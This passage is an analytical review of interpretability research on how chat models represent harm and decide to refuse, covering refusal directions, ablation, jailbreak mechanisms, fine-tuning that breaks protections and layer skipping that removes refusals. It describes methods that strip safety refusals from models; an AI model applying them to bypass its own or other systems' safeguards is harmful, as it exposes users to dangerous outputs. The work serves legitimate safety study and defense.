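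To see what the directions have in common, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders at three layers of Gemma. For each kind of refusal, they ranked 16,384 latents by how much more often each was active on refused requests than on harmless requests that the model answered, and kept the top 1,000. Any two lists from the same layer shared between 731 and 977 latents, compared with about 60 expected by chance. They interpret this as a shared core of refusal latents plus a tail of specialized ones, such as those for legal disclaimers or short expressions of confusion.

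The core is probably real, but the overlap may exaggerate its size. All but one of the 11 kinds used the same pool of harmless requests, and a list of 1,000 latents probably includes many that barely distinguish the two sets. The paper's count of latents common to all 11 lists is also impossible for at least one layer, where it reports 878 even though two of the lists share only 787.

A latent can also be active during refusals without causing them. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) analyzes a small model that sometimes declines a question instead of answering it wrongly. A latent associated with apologies was active on 97% of refusals, but increasing it never made the model open with an apology. A different latent, which writes the first token of the reply, had the causal effect.

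### Ablating one kind and ablating a mixture

Ablation separated the kinds of refusal more clearly than steering did. When Joad and colleagues ablated one safety direction in Gemma, at most 15% of refusals remained for each of the seven safety and content-policy kinds, compared with 34% to 45% for the other four kinds. A direction found from harmful requests therefore misses part of what makes the model decline incomplete or impossible requests. Arditi and colleagues tested only harmful requests, so this result limits their single-direction account less than it may seem to.

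Joad and colleagues also report a direction built from a mixture of all 11 kinds. According to the main text, it removed 87.1% of refusals in Qwen, 69.5% in Llama and 81.1% in Gemma, while directions from single kinds usually removed far fewer. They take this as evidence of a shared core. But according to the appendix, the Qwen figure comes from a direction built only from a fixed set of requests in the WildGuard dataset, while the Llama and Gemma figures are the best of five random draws from a mixture filtered for clear refusals. The table gives the appendix's figures for the share of refusals removed.

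| Source of the direction | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One kind of refusal (range over 11) | 0.9–91.8% | 14.1–39.8% | 0.0–14.1% |
| Fixed WildGuard set | 87.1% | 60.5% | 75.8% |
| Plain mixture (average of five draws) | 35.0% | 37.9% | 45.8% |
| Filtered mixture (average of five draws) | 51.4% | 65.5% | 78.9% |
| Filtered mixture (best of five draws) | 63.4% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

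The plain mixture most closely matches the main text's description, and it removed fewer than half of the refusals on average. In Qwen, the direction for harmless requests that sound dangerous removed 91.8% by itself, more than any mixture did, although the main text gives 73.5%. The Llama figures are also hard to interpret because the test used requests that Qwen had refused, and Llama might have answered some of them without any intervention.

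A shared component still looks likely, because the fixed WildGuard direction removed most refusals in all three models. Mixing the kinds doesn't explain its effectiveness, since one of the 11 single-kind directions also came from WildGuard and removed only 12.5% of refusals in Qwen and 1.8% in Gemma. The choice of a few dozen requests evidently matters a great deal, so when a direction fails to stop refusals, the cause may be how researchers estimated it rather than how the model refuses.

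Even the effective directions removed some kinds of refusal better than others. In Gemma, the fixed WildGuard direction removed 95.7% of the safety and content-policy refusals but only 25.0% of the others. The gap was much smaller in Qwen (92.4% against 75.7%) and Llama (64.5% against 53.3%), so the separation between kinds of refusal seems to vary by model.

### Reading out the decision

If the model represents its decision to refuse in one dimension, some direction should separate the requests it refuses from those it answers. Testing this with harmful and harmless requests is difficult, because a direction could succeed by tracking harmfulness alone. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) held harmfulness fixed by using 70 requests that were all harmful. Under the same conditions, Qwen 2.5 1.5B refused 41 of them and answered 29.

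Kwon measured how well a direction separates refused requests from answered ones by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen refused request scores higher than a randomly chosen answered one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. No single direction scored above 0.73. A linear probe, a classifier trained on the whole activation, reached about 0.85. Kwon concludes that the decision to refuse is spread over several dimensions.

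The conclusion doesn't follow from that comparison. A linear probe also scores an activation by its component along one direction, which is set by the probe's weights. Kwon's single directions were differences in means, so the result shows that they were a poor readout of the decision and that a trained direction was better. The sample was also small for a model whose activations have 1,536 numbers. In SmolLM2, another small model, the probe did no better than the best single direction.

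### One dominant direction with smaller ones feeding it

Several directions could affect refusal by influencing the one that matters most. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, found some evidence of this in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They gave the model further safety training on harmful requests disguised with known jailbreak methods, then compared its activations before and after.

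At each layer, they fitted a linear map, Wx + b, that predicts the activation after training from the activation x before training. If training had changed nothing, W would be the identity matrix I, which leaves every vector as it is. They therefore decomposed W − I into orthogonal directions, ordered by how much of the change each explains.

The largest direction, which Pan and colleagues call the dominant direction, predicted refusals accurately in the later layers. The smaller ones responded to features of the request that aren't harmful in themselves, such as a hypothetical setting or a mention of ChatGPT, which is common in role-play jailbreaks. Pan and colleagues also traced how directions in layer 14 influence the dominant direction in layer 25. The direction that tracks harmful subject matter had the largest positive influence (0.517 on their scale), while the one for hypothetical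 settings had a negative influence (−0.108). This resembles the toy case with one sum, except that some terms count against refusal.

Ablation gave similar results. When Pan and colleagues removed one of the smaller directions, the model stopped refusing requests disguised by one jailbreak method but still refused the others. Removing the dominant direction from layer 25 eliminated all of the fine-tuned model's refusals.

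These findings describe what one model learned from one round of extra training. The method can't detect features the model already had, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had learned to refuse before that round. The training data consisted largely of specific jailbreak methods, so it isn't surprising that some of the new directions correspond to them. Pan and colleagues suggest that safety training may teach models spurious correlations with surface patterns like these. A model trained on more varied data might have a different set of smaller directions.

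### Backups and repetition across layers

A model could also have routes to refusal that stay unused until another route fails. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (Prakash, Yeo et al., 2025) looked for sparse autoencoder latents whose ablation stops refusals in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Of the latents the search marked as critical, 77 of 110 in Llama and 1,656 of 2,538 in Gemma were inactive on the requests they were supposed to matter for.

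The intervention became much less effective when Prakash and colleagues ablated only the active latents, even though ablating the inactive ones should do nothing. In Llama it worked on 372 of 861 harmful requests, down from about 600, and in Gemma on 103, down from about 280. They conclude that suppressing the active latents switches on dormant ones, which then help to restore the refusal. They call these dormant latents "hydra" features, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one.

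The evidence that the dormant latents are a true backup is stronger for Gemma than for Llama. In Llama, 74% of them became active after the ablation, almost always on the token that marks the beginning of the text. That token comes before the request and can attend only to itself, so latent activity there can't depend on what the user asked, and those latents can't be a second detector of harmful requests. They might support a general tendency to refuse, or their activation might be a side effect of ablating many latents at once.

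Prakash and colleagues tested the role of these latents by increasing them on the first token while asking harmless questions. Gemma began to describe meditation as potentially harmful, and with larger increases it refused to discuss it. Llama repeated the word "no" but did not clearly refuse.

The number of latents isn't a reliable count of mechanisms, because a second autoencoder might divide the same refusal behavior into quite different pieces. Prakash and colleagues cite a finding by Paulo and Belrose that autoencoders trained on the same data from different starting points share only about 30% of their latents.

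Redundancy across layers is easier to establish. Prakash and colleagues found that in both Gemma and Llama, the activations of harmful requests become more similar to the refusal direction with each layer, up to the layer where they computed it. Pan and colleagues observed something similar after their safety training. Their predictions of refusal stopped getting more accurate beyond layer 15 but kept getting more confident. At most layers, the dominant direction drew mainly on its counterpart in the previous layer. Later layers therefore seem to strengthen a signal already present in earlier ones.

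This may be why disabling six attention heads didn't stop Llama 2 from refusing. It also fits Wollschläger and colleagues' finding that ablating the differences in means from several layers worked no better than ablating one, as we would expect if those directions largely repeat each other.

A single direction can control refusal even if many parts of the model produce the refusal signal, provided that they all write along that direction. Ablating the direction at every layer and token then removes all their contributions, including that of a part that became active only because another had failed. Ablating it at one early layer is a different test, because later layers could write the signal back into the residual stream before the model begins its reply.

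## Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

A refusal direction found by difference in means could represent the harmfulness of a request, the model's decision to refuse it, or a mixture of the two.

In this research, a model recognises harm if its activations contain information about whether a request is harmful. It decides to refuse if its activations favour a refusal over an answer. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) measures recognition by how well a linear probe separates harmful requests from harmless ones. It measures support for refusal by how strongly the residual stream favours tokens typical of refusals over those typical of compliance. This definition of recognition is modest because a probe can find information that the model never uses.

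Recognising harm and refusing usually occur together, so they are easiest to tell apart when a model answers a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. When a model answers a harmful request, its activations should resemble those for harmful requests it refuses if it recognised the harm, and those for harmless requests if it did not.

### Clustering at two tokens

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied these cases in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 chat models. They had noticed that models refuse fewer harmful requests when the prompt lacks the template tokens that normally follow the request, which suggests that part of the decision forms at those tokens. They therefore compared the last token of the request with the last template token before the reply. The model can attend to the whole request from either position.

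Researchers compared language model activations at two positions, the last token of the request and the last token of the template, just before the reply. At each position, they located one cluster of activations for refused harmful requests and another for accepted harmless ones. They then checked which cluster was closer to the activations for harmful requests that were accepted and harmless requests that were refused. At the last token of the request, accepted harmful requests were closer to the harmful cluster, and refused harmless requests were closer to the harmless one. At the last template token the pattern reversed, and requests were closer to the cluster that got the same response. The activations therefore seem to be organized by harmfulness at the end of the request and by refusal just before the reply.

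The forum version of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* adds results for all the template tokens and the three tokens before them. The last token of the request was the only one where both exceptional groups clustered by harmfulness in every model. The post also raises an objection to the paper's own interpretation, that the last template token might still represent harmfulness, but wrongly. Clustering can't rule this out, because a model that had come to misjudge a harmful request as harmless by that point would answer it, and the activation there would fall in the harmless cluster.

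Refused harmless requests may also differ from refused harmful ones in ways that can't be seen in this comparison. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) computed the direction pointing from the harmless requests a model answers to the harmless requests it refuses. This direction differs from the one for refusing harmful requests, and it changes from layer to layer.

Zhao and colleagues took the difference in means at the last token of the request as the harmfulness direction, and the difference in means at the last template token as the refusal direction. In Llama 2, they found that the cosine similarity between the two directions is only about 0.1, an angle of about 84 degrees. Steering the models along either direction makes them refuse harmless requests.

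The low cosine between the harmfulness and refusal directions is weaker evidence for two concepts than it seems, because the directions come from different tokens and even a single concept can have different directions at different tokens. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) computed one harmfulness direction for Qwen 2.5 7B at the end of the request and another over the start of the reply. The cosine between these two was 0.19 at layer 12 and 0.31 at layer 27. To show that harmfulness and refusal are separate, researchers need an experiment in which the two concepts have different effects.

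### The reply inversion test

Zhao and colleagues designed an experiment to separate a model's recognition of harm from its decision to refuse. After the request, they added a question asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. "Certainly" would ordinarily begin an answer to the request and "No" a refusal, but here the model should say "Certainly" if it classifies the request as harmful. A harm signal therefore pushes the model towards "Certainly", while a refusal signal pushes it towards "No".

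The table shows the pattern for two example requests. The researchers added the harmfulness direction to the harmless request and subtracted it from the harmful one.

| Request | No steering | Steering with harmfulness | Adding refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | "No" | "Certainly" | "No" |
| Make a bomb | "Certainly" | "No" | "No" |

Adding the harmfulness direction to the cake request makes the model say that the request could cause harm. A direction that only produced refusals would instead favor the answer "No". This is good causal evidence that the harmfulness direction affects how the model judges a request.

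Zhao and colleagues also conclude that the refusal direction generally leaves the model's judgement unchanged, because the model still answers "No" about the cake. The result for the bomb suggests a different explanation. Adding the direction changed that answer from "Certainly" to "No", which means that it pushes the model towards "No" even when that is the wrong answer. The same push would produce "No" for the cake however the model judged the request. The test shows that adding the direction doesn't make the model call a harmless request harmful, but it can't show that the underlying judgement is intact.

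A reader of the forum post noted that the "refusal rate" plotted for this test is the share of "No" answers, and that answering "No" to a question is different from declining to answer it. The reader argued that the refusal direction had failed to produce a true refusal, which might undermine the claim that this direction mediates refusal.

One of the authors replied that the direction's name describes its function. The author suspects that models learn during fine-tuning to refuse by producing certain tokens, which vary with the context, and that the direction mostly encodes producing them. The author accepted that this may be shallower than what the reader meant by refusal, and added that when the model isn't told to choose between two words, steering can make it either ignore the question and decline or answer with something like "No".

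Since the English refusal direction also works in other languages, this account is plausible only if "refusal tokens" means any words with a negative or declining sense.

### From recognition to refusal

Adding the harmfulness direction can also cause refusals, so recognising harm probably contributes to the decision to refuse. Two other papers indicate that this link depends on later parts of the network. In *Knowing without Acting* (2026), even a very large increase in the recognition signal did not produce refusals when the attention heads that carry the refusal signal were disabled. This is compatible with Zhao and colleagues' steering result, which they obtained with those heads intact.

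*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) examined a multilingual mixture-of-experts model. The change in the residual stream that accompanies a refusal was nearly orthogonal to the harm direction at every layer (absolute cosine at most 0.10). When the researchers added the harm direction at layer 10, a refusal token became more likely in predictions read out from the layers soon after. The effect then faded, and by the last layer reported the token was less likely than without steering. Evidently, harm recognition can be present, and even amplified, without making the model's output more likely to be a refusal.

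Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions vary more between categories of risk than refusal directions do. Refusal may also depend on more than harm, since *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* reports that Llama's refusals respond to broader moral content.

### Harm signals after refusal fails

If recognition and refusal are separate, suppressing refusal might not affect recognition. Zhao and colleagues tested this with jailbreak prompts, which disguise or surround a harmful request so that the model answers it. They scored each prompt by how much closer its activation was to one cluster than to the other. Jailbreaks pushed the refusal score below zero overall. The harmfulness score remained high for some kinds of jailbreak, so the model's activations still marked those requests as harmful even when it answered them.

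Fine-tuning models to accept harmful requests produced a similar separation. The models' behavior changed, but the harmfulness signal stayed largely the same. This supports the view that a model can stop refusing without losing the information on which it based its refusals, but it doesn't establish that the fine-tuned model still uses that information.

Zhao and colleagues built a detector, Latent Guard, that classifies a request by the harmfulness cluster its activation falls into. On harmful requests that had used persuasion to jailbreak Qwen2, Latent Guard was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content. Persuasion was one of Latent Guard's best categories, and Zhao and colleagues describe its performance across jailbreak methods as comparable or better. The comparison still shows that a model's activations can contain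 usable evidence that a request is harmful even when the model goes on to answer it.

### Harm signals before and during the reply

Chua and colleagues compared the harmfulness and refusal directions across layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two are most similar around layer 12 and separate in the later layers, especially from layer 20 to layer 28. Qwen 2.5 7B has no such peak in its middle layers, and the cosine similarity between its two directions is only 0.05 to 0.17 through most of the network. The pattern in Llama therefore may not hold for chat models in general.

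They then compared three kinds of successful jailbreak at layer 27 of Llama. The figures below describe the signals in the prompt, before the model writes anything.

| Disguise | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| A persona for the model to adopt | Present | Suppressed |
| A reworded request | Suppressed | Present |
| A request in the form of code | Suppressed | Suppressed |

The persona jailbreak fits the idea that a model can recognize harm and answer anyway. With code, the model seems to miss the harm at first, since the activations are close to those of harmless prompts. The reworded requests are harder to explain, because Chua and colleagues write that jailbreaks succeed by suppressing one or both signals, but the refusal signal was active and the model still complied. Either the component along the refusal direction at layer 27 is not enough to cause a refusal, or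 the decision depends on layers or directions that this measurement leaves out.

To study the reply, Chua and colleagues averaged activations over its first 32 tokens. They computed a harmfulness direction by subtracting the activations for harmless replies from those for harmful replies, and a refusal direction by subtracting the activations for harmful replies from those for refusals. Near the end of Llama's network, each direction was aligned with the prompt direction for the same concept and nearly at right angles to the direction for the other concept. The separation was less clear in Qwen, where the two reply directions had a cosine of 0.69 at layer 27.

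The harmfulness signal returned during the reply, strongly for personas and reworded requests and moderately for code. Chua and colleagues conclude that a model can recognise harmful content as it writes it, even if it didn't recognise the request as harmful. The refusal signal also returned for personas and reworded requests, but in their view too late to change a reply that had already begun.

This evidence is suggestive, but the signals are probably weaker than it indicates, because the comparison uses the token where the signal peaked for each kind of jailbreak. The direction could also be responding to the dangerous subject matter in a harmful reply without the model judging the reply to be wrong. The result does show that text the model has already written can make harm easier to detect than the disguised request did.

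### Training the signals to occur together

Chua and colleagues used these findings to design a training method, also called HARC. It adds a small set of trainable weights to the model and rewards activations in which both signals are present on harmful requests and absent on harmless ones. For a harmful request, the loss, which training tries to reduce, is

L = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

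where p_harm is the cosine between the activation at the last token of the request and the harmfulness direction, p_ref is the corresponding value for refusal at the template token, and m is a target that both should reach. For a harmless request it is

L = max(0, p_harm) + max(0, p_ref)

Suppose m is 0.5 and a harmful request has a harmfulness signal of 0.6 but a refusal signal of only 0.1. The loss is 0 + 0.4, so training strengthens only the refusal signal. Similar terms apply during the reply. Two more terms train the model to refuse harmful requests and keep its replies to harmless ones close to the original model's.

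Each half of the formula contains only one of the signals, so the formula doesn't link them directly. They become linked because training raises both on the same requests. Chua and colleagues also recomputed the two directions as the model changed. After training, the directions were much more alike in layers 25 to 28 of Llama, where the team had applied the loss, and in later layers.

On Llama 3.1 8B, average harmful compliance across four jailbreak methods fell from 43.0% to 9.2%. The table compares HARC with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. XSTest contains harmless requests that sound dangerous.

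| Llama 3.1 8B | Original | Ordinary fine-tuning | HARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance, four methods | 43.0% | 15.7% | 9.2% |
| Harmful compliance, code only | 35.0% | 45.5% | 29.0% |
| Over-refusal on XSTest | 10.9% | 23.9% | 3.5% |
| Over-refusal on CoCoNot | 7.4% | 27.5% | 8.1% |

Ordinary fine-tuning accounts for about four fifths of the reduction in harmful compliance, so most of the reduction doesn't depend on coupling the signals. HARC's clearer advantage is that over-refusal barely rose on one test and fell on the other. This advantage may not come entirely from the coupling, because the ordinary fine-tuning also lacked the term that keeps harmless replies close to the original model's.

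HARC worked least well on requests written as code. This may be because the training data contained few of them, leaving the model little chance to learn to detect harm in them. That is likelier than the explanation Chua and colleagues give, which is that activations with almost no component along the two directions give training almost nothing to amplify. For an activation h of length ‖h‖, the gradient of its cosine p with a fixed direction has length √(1 − p²)/‖h‖. This is greatest when p is 0, so training should push these activations strongly.

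Chua and colleagues found that further fine-tuning on only about 160 harmful examples could break HARC's protection. They suspect that HARC is vulnerable because it changes only a small part of the model's activations, which is also why it preserves the model's other abilities.

### Harm is readable before the behavior is settled

Two papers from October 2026 separate recognising harm from refusing by changing how much computation a model does. *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) studies models that pass their activations through the same block of layers several times. The number of passes, or loops, can change without retraining. The paper mainly studies Ouro models, which were trained with four loops.

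In the 1.4-billion-parameter reasoning version of Ouro, a probe could tell harmful from harmless requests with an AUC of 0.967 after one loop and 0.986 after four. Refusal needed more loops. The model complied with 62.2% of harmful requests with one loop, 20.5% with two and 3.8% with four. Those rates exclude incoherent answers, so the one-loop figure covers only 98 of 260 harmful requests. With two loops, nearly all the answers were coherent and the model kept 89% of its accuracy on math problems, so a general breakdown doesn't explain why it refused less often.

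Azizi and colleagues suggest that the refusal direction has not settled after one loop, when its cosine similarity with the final refusal direction was only 0.486 in this model. In a larger Ouro model it was 0.842, and that model also lost less of its refusal behavior. When they added the final direction to the smaller model after one loop, refusals of harmful requests rose from 32% to 91%, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 49% to 69%. In the other two models tested, adding the direction increased both rates by similar amounts, so it restored refusals but barely made them more selective.

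Ablating the refusal direction with all four loops also had uneven results. It reduced refusals of harmful requests from 95% to 13% in the standard 1.4-billion-parameter model, but only from 98% to 75% in the reasoning version and from 95% to 89% in the larger reasoning model. A single direction explains refusal well in the standard model but poorly in the two reasoning models.

Reducing a model's computation can harm other abilities more than refusal. When Azizi and colleagues removed two of the 28 layers from Qwen3 1.7B, an ordinary, non-looped model, it kept 89% of its refusal behavior and 63% of its math accuracy. Ouro's refusals may be fragile because it was trained for safety at only one number of loops, rather than because models generally recognize harm early in their computation and decide to refuse later.

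*SafeDepth* (Li and Harris, 2026) studied methods that save computation by skipping some layers for some tokens. With one such method, Llama 3 8B gave harmful responses to 41.7% of a set of harmful requests, up from 8.3% when it used every layer. A probe could already detect harm at layer 16 with an AUC of 0.946, and this method skips only later layers, 17 to 32.

For 62 of 200 harmful requests, the model gave a harmful answer even though a probe at layer 20 still classified the request as harmful. Li and Harris then skipped or restored a single later layer while keeping the request the same. Skipping a layer turned six refusals into harmful answers, and restoring one turned one harmful answer into a refusal. Another 170 refusals did not change. A single later layer can therefore reverse the outcome but rarely does, which fits the earlier evidence that many layers repeat the refusal signal.

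The skipped layers mattered most while the model was reading the request. Restoring them all at that stage cut harmful responses from 41.7% to 9.6%, compared with 36.4% when they were restored only while the model wrote its reply. Much of the decision to refuse therefore seems to form after harm becomes detectable but before the reply begins.

Another case illustrates the difference between a task and the tendency to refuse it. Li and Harris asked a model for a tutorial on finding and repairing security flaws. At layer 16, they replaced the activation of the request's last token with one from a request to exploit such flaws. The model first said it couldn't provide tutorials, then outlined how to repair the flaws anyway. A random replacement of the same size did not produce the opening refusal. This is only one example, but it resembles the pie experiment on Llama 2, where the model refused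 but stayed on the subject.

### Danger or wording

All these findings depend on the harmfulness signal being related to harm. A critic on a research forum has argued that such directions instead track register, the form of a text, such as whether it is a command or a statement. The critic wrote 20 sets of four sentences, one for each combination of harmful or harmless subject and command or statement, and measured each sentence's component along a supposed refusal direction in nine models. Register had a much larger effect than subject (partial η², a measure of effect size, was 0.638 for register and 0.083 for subject). Within the sets, the harmless sentence usually scored higher than the harmful one.

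These results are weak evidence about the directions that Arditi's and Zhao's groups found. The critic derived one direction from pairs of reply openings, such as "I can't" and "Of course", but did not show that ablating it stops refusals. The critic designed a second direction to capture subject matter, but it also responded mostly to register. It was the main axis along which the differences between harmful and harmless commands varied. Such an analysis normally first subtracts the average difference, which is what the difference-in-means method uses.

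A broader version of the objection has better evidence. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on the activations of several chat models to separate standard sets of harmful and harmless prompts. The classifiers were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the same sets. The researchers then replaced the dangerous content of the harmful prompts but kept the sentence structure, so that a request about a bomb became one about bread. A classifier for Llama 3.1 8B recognized only 20.6% of these prompts as harmless. When the researchers also changed the phrasing, its accuracy rose to 96.0%. The classifiers had learned how harmful prompts in the datasets tend to be written. They also reacted to particular words, and wrongly flagged 40–80% of XSTest's harmless requests.

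This seriously weakens any claim that rests only on a probe's high score. In HARC, for example, the harmful and harmless prompts came from two different datasets, so the harmfulness direction could include differences in style. The AUCs from the Ouro and layer-skipping experiments deserve some caution for the same reason, although Azizi and colleagues matched part of their prompts by topic. But even if a classifier learns wording because that is enough to separate its training data, the model may still represent harm.

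To control for wording, *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) tested Falcon Mamba, a model with no attention layers, on harmful and harmless XSTest prompts with similar surface features. A probe that used only those features scored close to chance (AUC 0.54), while probes on parts of the model's internal state still separated the prompts. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026) added the difference between harmful and neutral prompts to Gemma 2 9B's activations when the request was about the model itself. The model still refused, but its replies used about four times as many words related to safety and harm. Random directions did not have this effect. A direction that encoded only whether the prompt was a command would be unlikely to have it either, or to change the model's answer in the reply inversion test.

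In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of grammar on recognition and refusal separately. They rewrote 100 harmful commands and 100 harmless ones on related subjects in seven other forms, including questions and passive sentences. A classifier trained to recognize harm only from commands was about 70% accurate on both commands and the other forms. That is modest when chance is 50%, but the similar accuracy across forms means that the signal the classifier found doesn't depend on the request being a command.

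Klerings and colleagues found that refusal depended on the grammatical form of a request. All 16 models they tested complied with harmful requests more often in at least one other form than as commands. The increase ranged from 15 to 71 percentage points when they counted a request as answered if any of ten attempts succeeded. Using sparse autoencoders, they found a latent in Gemma 2 2B that responds to commands. Increasing it made the model refuse every harmful request that it had previously answered in another form, but also caused refusals on 49–66% of harmless requests with similar subjects.

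Klerings and colleagues compare refusal to a soft AND gate, which responds most reliably when a request is both harmful and a command. They found no evidence that the command form alone made the model refuse everyday requests. Reducing the latent on harmful commands led to harmful answers in only 8% of cases, so harm can often sustain a refusal without the grammatical cue. The register objection therefore applies more strongly to the decision to refuse than to the recognition of harm. They attribute the dependence on the command form to safety data dominated by commands, which would teach a model to refuse harmful requests mainly when they are phrased that way.

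## How training shapes the refusal direction

The safety data might explain why refusal is compact, just as it might explain why refusal depends on commands. A model may learn from thousands of refusals that open with nearly the same words, and a single direction could be enough to start them all. If so, training on refusals with more varied wording should produce a less compact mechanism, whereas the wording should matter much less if the compactness has another cause.

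### Refusal in base models

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found in *Base LLMs refuse too* that models refuse some harmful requests even before fine-tuning, whereas Arditi and colleagues wrote that models develop refusal only during fine-tuning. Kissane's team gave 100 harmful requests to three base models and to the chat model built from each. On average, the base models refused 48% of the requests and the chat models 90%, while both refused 3% of harmless requests. The team counted refusals by looking for stock phrases, so they probably missed some of the base models' refusals.

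In two of the base models, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, refusal also depended on the chat model's refusal direction. Adding that direction made them refuse more than 88% of harmful requests, and ablating it stopped nearly all their refusals. Kissane and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mostly strengthened a mechanism these models already had.

Both models may still have learned the mechanism from chatbots, since they came out after ChatGPT and their pretraining text could include its refusals. A reader of the post added that Gemma 2's developers had filtered unsafe text out of its pretraining data, and that Qwen 2, the successor to Qwen 1.5, had been trained on instruction data before it was released as a base model.

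LLaMA 1 7B is a cleaner test because its web text predates ChatGPT. It refused about half of the harmful requests, bluntly and briefly, and ablation did not stop these refusals. Vicuna, the chat model built from LLaMA 1, stopped refusing when its own refusal direction was ablated, but not when the base model's direction was. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have given Vicuna a new way of refusing. However, LLaMA 1 was a weaker model that sometimes just repeated the request, which could explain part of the difference.

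A base model's refusals depend heavily on the prompt. Pythia 12B refused 13% of harmful requests with a plain template and 100% when the prompt introduced a helpful, polite assistant. One reader suggested that assistants in ordinary text often decline harmful instructions, so a model that predicts text will sometimes predict a refusal.

Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, found no working refusal direction in the base version of OLMo 2 1B, which rarely refused requests. After supervised fine-tuning, the model refused nearly all of the 60 harmful requests tested, and its refusal direction was already close to that of the finished model. Ablating this direction had a larger effect after the later training stages, though the direction barely changed.

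Pretraining can evidently teach a model to refuse. In this small sample, however, only two base models shared a refusal direction with their chat versions, and the pretraining data for both may have included chatbot refusals. That fits the idea that the direction comes from how assistants refuse, whether the examples appear in pretraining or fine-tuning.

### Harm stays spread out

Maruyama and Pace provide evidence against another possible explanation for a compact refusal direction, that the model's representation of harm is itself compact. They studied 39 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, saved between the start of pretraining and the finished chat model. At each checkpoint they computed a difference-in-means direction for each of seven kinds of harmful request, including violence, financial crime and privacy violations.

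The seven directions remained distinct throughout training. Their relations to each other formed early in pretraining and then changed little, with privacy remaining the furthest from the rest. The largest single change in the directions came at supervised fine-tuning and persisted through the later stages. During fine-tuning, privacy and hate speech moved somewhat closer to a general harm direction.

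Some of this structure reflects wording. The directions separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly even in an untrained network. When the harmless requests had the same sentence structure as the harmful ones, accuracy was near chance before training and generally rose as training progressed.

Maruyama and Pace then added directions from six checkpoints to the finished model, which normally refused about 31% of a mixed set of harmful and harmless questions. The earliest directions tended to make its output incoherent. Pretraining directions from step 100,000 onward changed the refusal rate modestly, and directions from after fine-tuning raised it sharply even at low strength. Subtracting the directions reduced refusals only a little, which suggests that harmfulness is just one of the things that lead the model to refuse.

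The natural interpretation is that the model learns to represent harm during pretraining and that fine-tuning then connects this representation to refusal. But a direction from early in training might fail in the finished model because training has changed the coordinates in which the model represents harm. An earlier draft by Maruyama and Pace reports that directions from about step 80,000 onward still separated harmful from harmless requests after fine-tuning, which suggests that the change was only partial. However, the wording of the requests can inflate scores on the test they used.

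If this reading is right, the model represents several kinds of harm separately, and fine-tuning teaches it to refuse them all in much the same way.

### Stable rank

Labunets explains how identical openings could cause this compression. To learn a refusal, a model has to make its first token more likely. In the last layer, a training step therefore pushes the activation in the direction

w_r − Σₖ pₖwₖ

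where w_r is the vector that the output layer uses for the refusal's first token, r. The sum is the average of the vectors for all tokens, weighted by the probability pₖ that the model currently gives each one. If every refusal starts with "I", the term w_r is the same for every request, so requests about bombs and requests about fraud push the activations in similar directions.

Stable rank measures how many directions a set of vectors spreads over. For each refused request, take its activation minus the average harmless activation, and make the results the rows of a matrix M. Then

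sr(M) = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

The numerator is the sum of the squared lengths of the rows. The denominator, σ₁², is the largest part of that sum that lies along any single direction.

Suppose four refused requests are each represented by a row of two coordinates. If all four rows are (3, 0), the squared entries sum to 36, all of it along the first axis, so the stable rank is 36/36 = 1. If two rows are (3, 0) and two are (0, 3), the sum is still 36, but no direction accounts for more than 18, so the stable rank is 36/18 = 2. If three rows are (3, 0) and one is (0, 3), the stable rank is 36/27, or about 1.33.

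The average row is the difference in means, which is the direction that ablation removes. When all four rows are the same, ablation removes them entirely. In the three-to-one case, the average is (2.25, 0.75), and ablating that direction removes 90% of each (3, 0) row's squared length but only 10% of the (0, 3) row's. A refusal that works differently from the majority could therefore survive ablation.

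However, a high stable rank doesn't guarantee that refusal survives ablation. In the two-and-two case, ablation turns (3, 0) into (1.5, −1.5). If the model refuses when the sum of the coordinates is large, it no longer refuses, because the sum is now zero, even though the stable rank was 2. The refusal could survive if one large coordinate were enough to cause it. Labunets acknowledges that stable rank doesn't measure how strongly a direction controls behavior.

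Stable rank can also be computed for the openings of the refusals. Each refusal becomes a row of a matrix, with a 1 in the column for its first token and zeros elsewhere. The stable rank of this matrix is 1 divided by the share of refusals that begin with the most common first token, so it is 1 if all the refusals begin with the same token and 16 if sixteen first tokens are equally common. The activations of the finished OLMo 2 had a stable rank of only about 1 to 3 on sets of 60 harmful prompts.

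### Training on varied openings

Labunets tested the explanation by teaching versions of OLMo 2 1B to refuse the same 40 harmless chemistry questions. The refusals began with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different tokens, depending on the version, with each token used equally often. Labunets trained each version until it refused at least 60% of the questions. Versions with more opening tokens had a higher stable rank, especially in the middle and late layers, and ablation removed fewer of their refusals.

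Labunets also tracked two of the versions throughout training. At its most effective, ablation lowered the refusal rate by 55 percentage points in the version with eight openings and by 37.5 points in the one with sixteen, a difference of seven refusals on 40 questions. The amount of training may account for some of this difference, because the effect of ablation weakened in both versions as training continued, and they needed different numbers of steps to reach the 60% mark.

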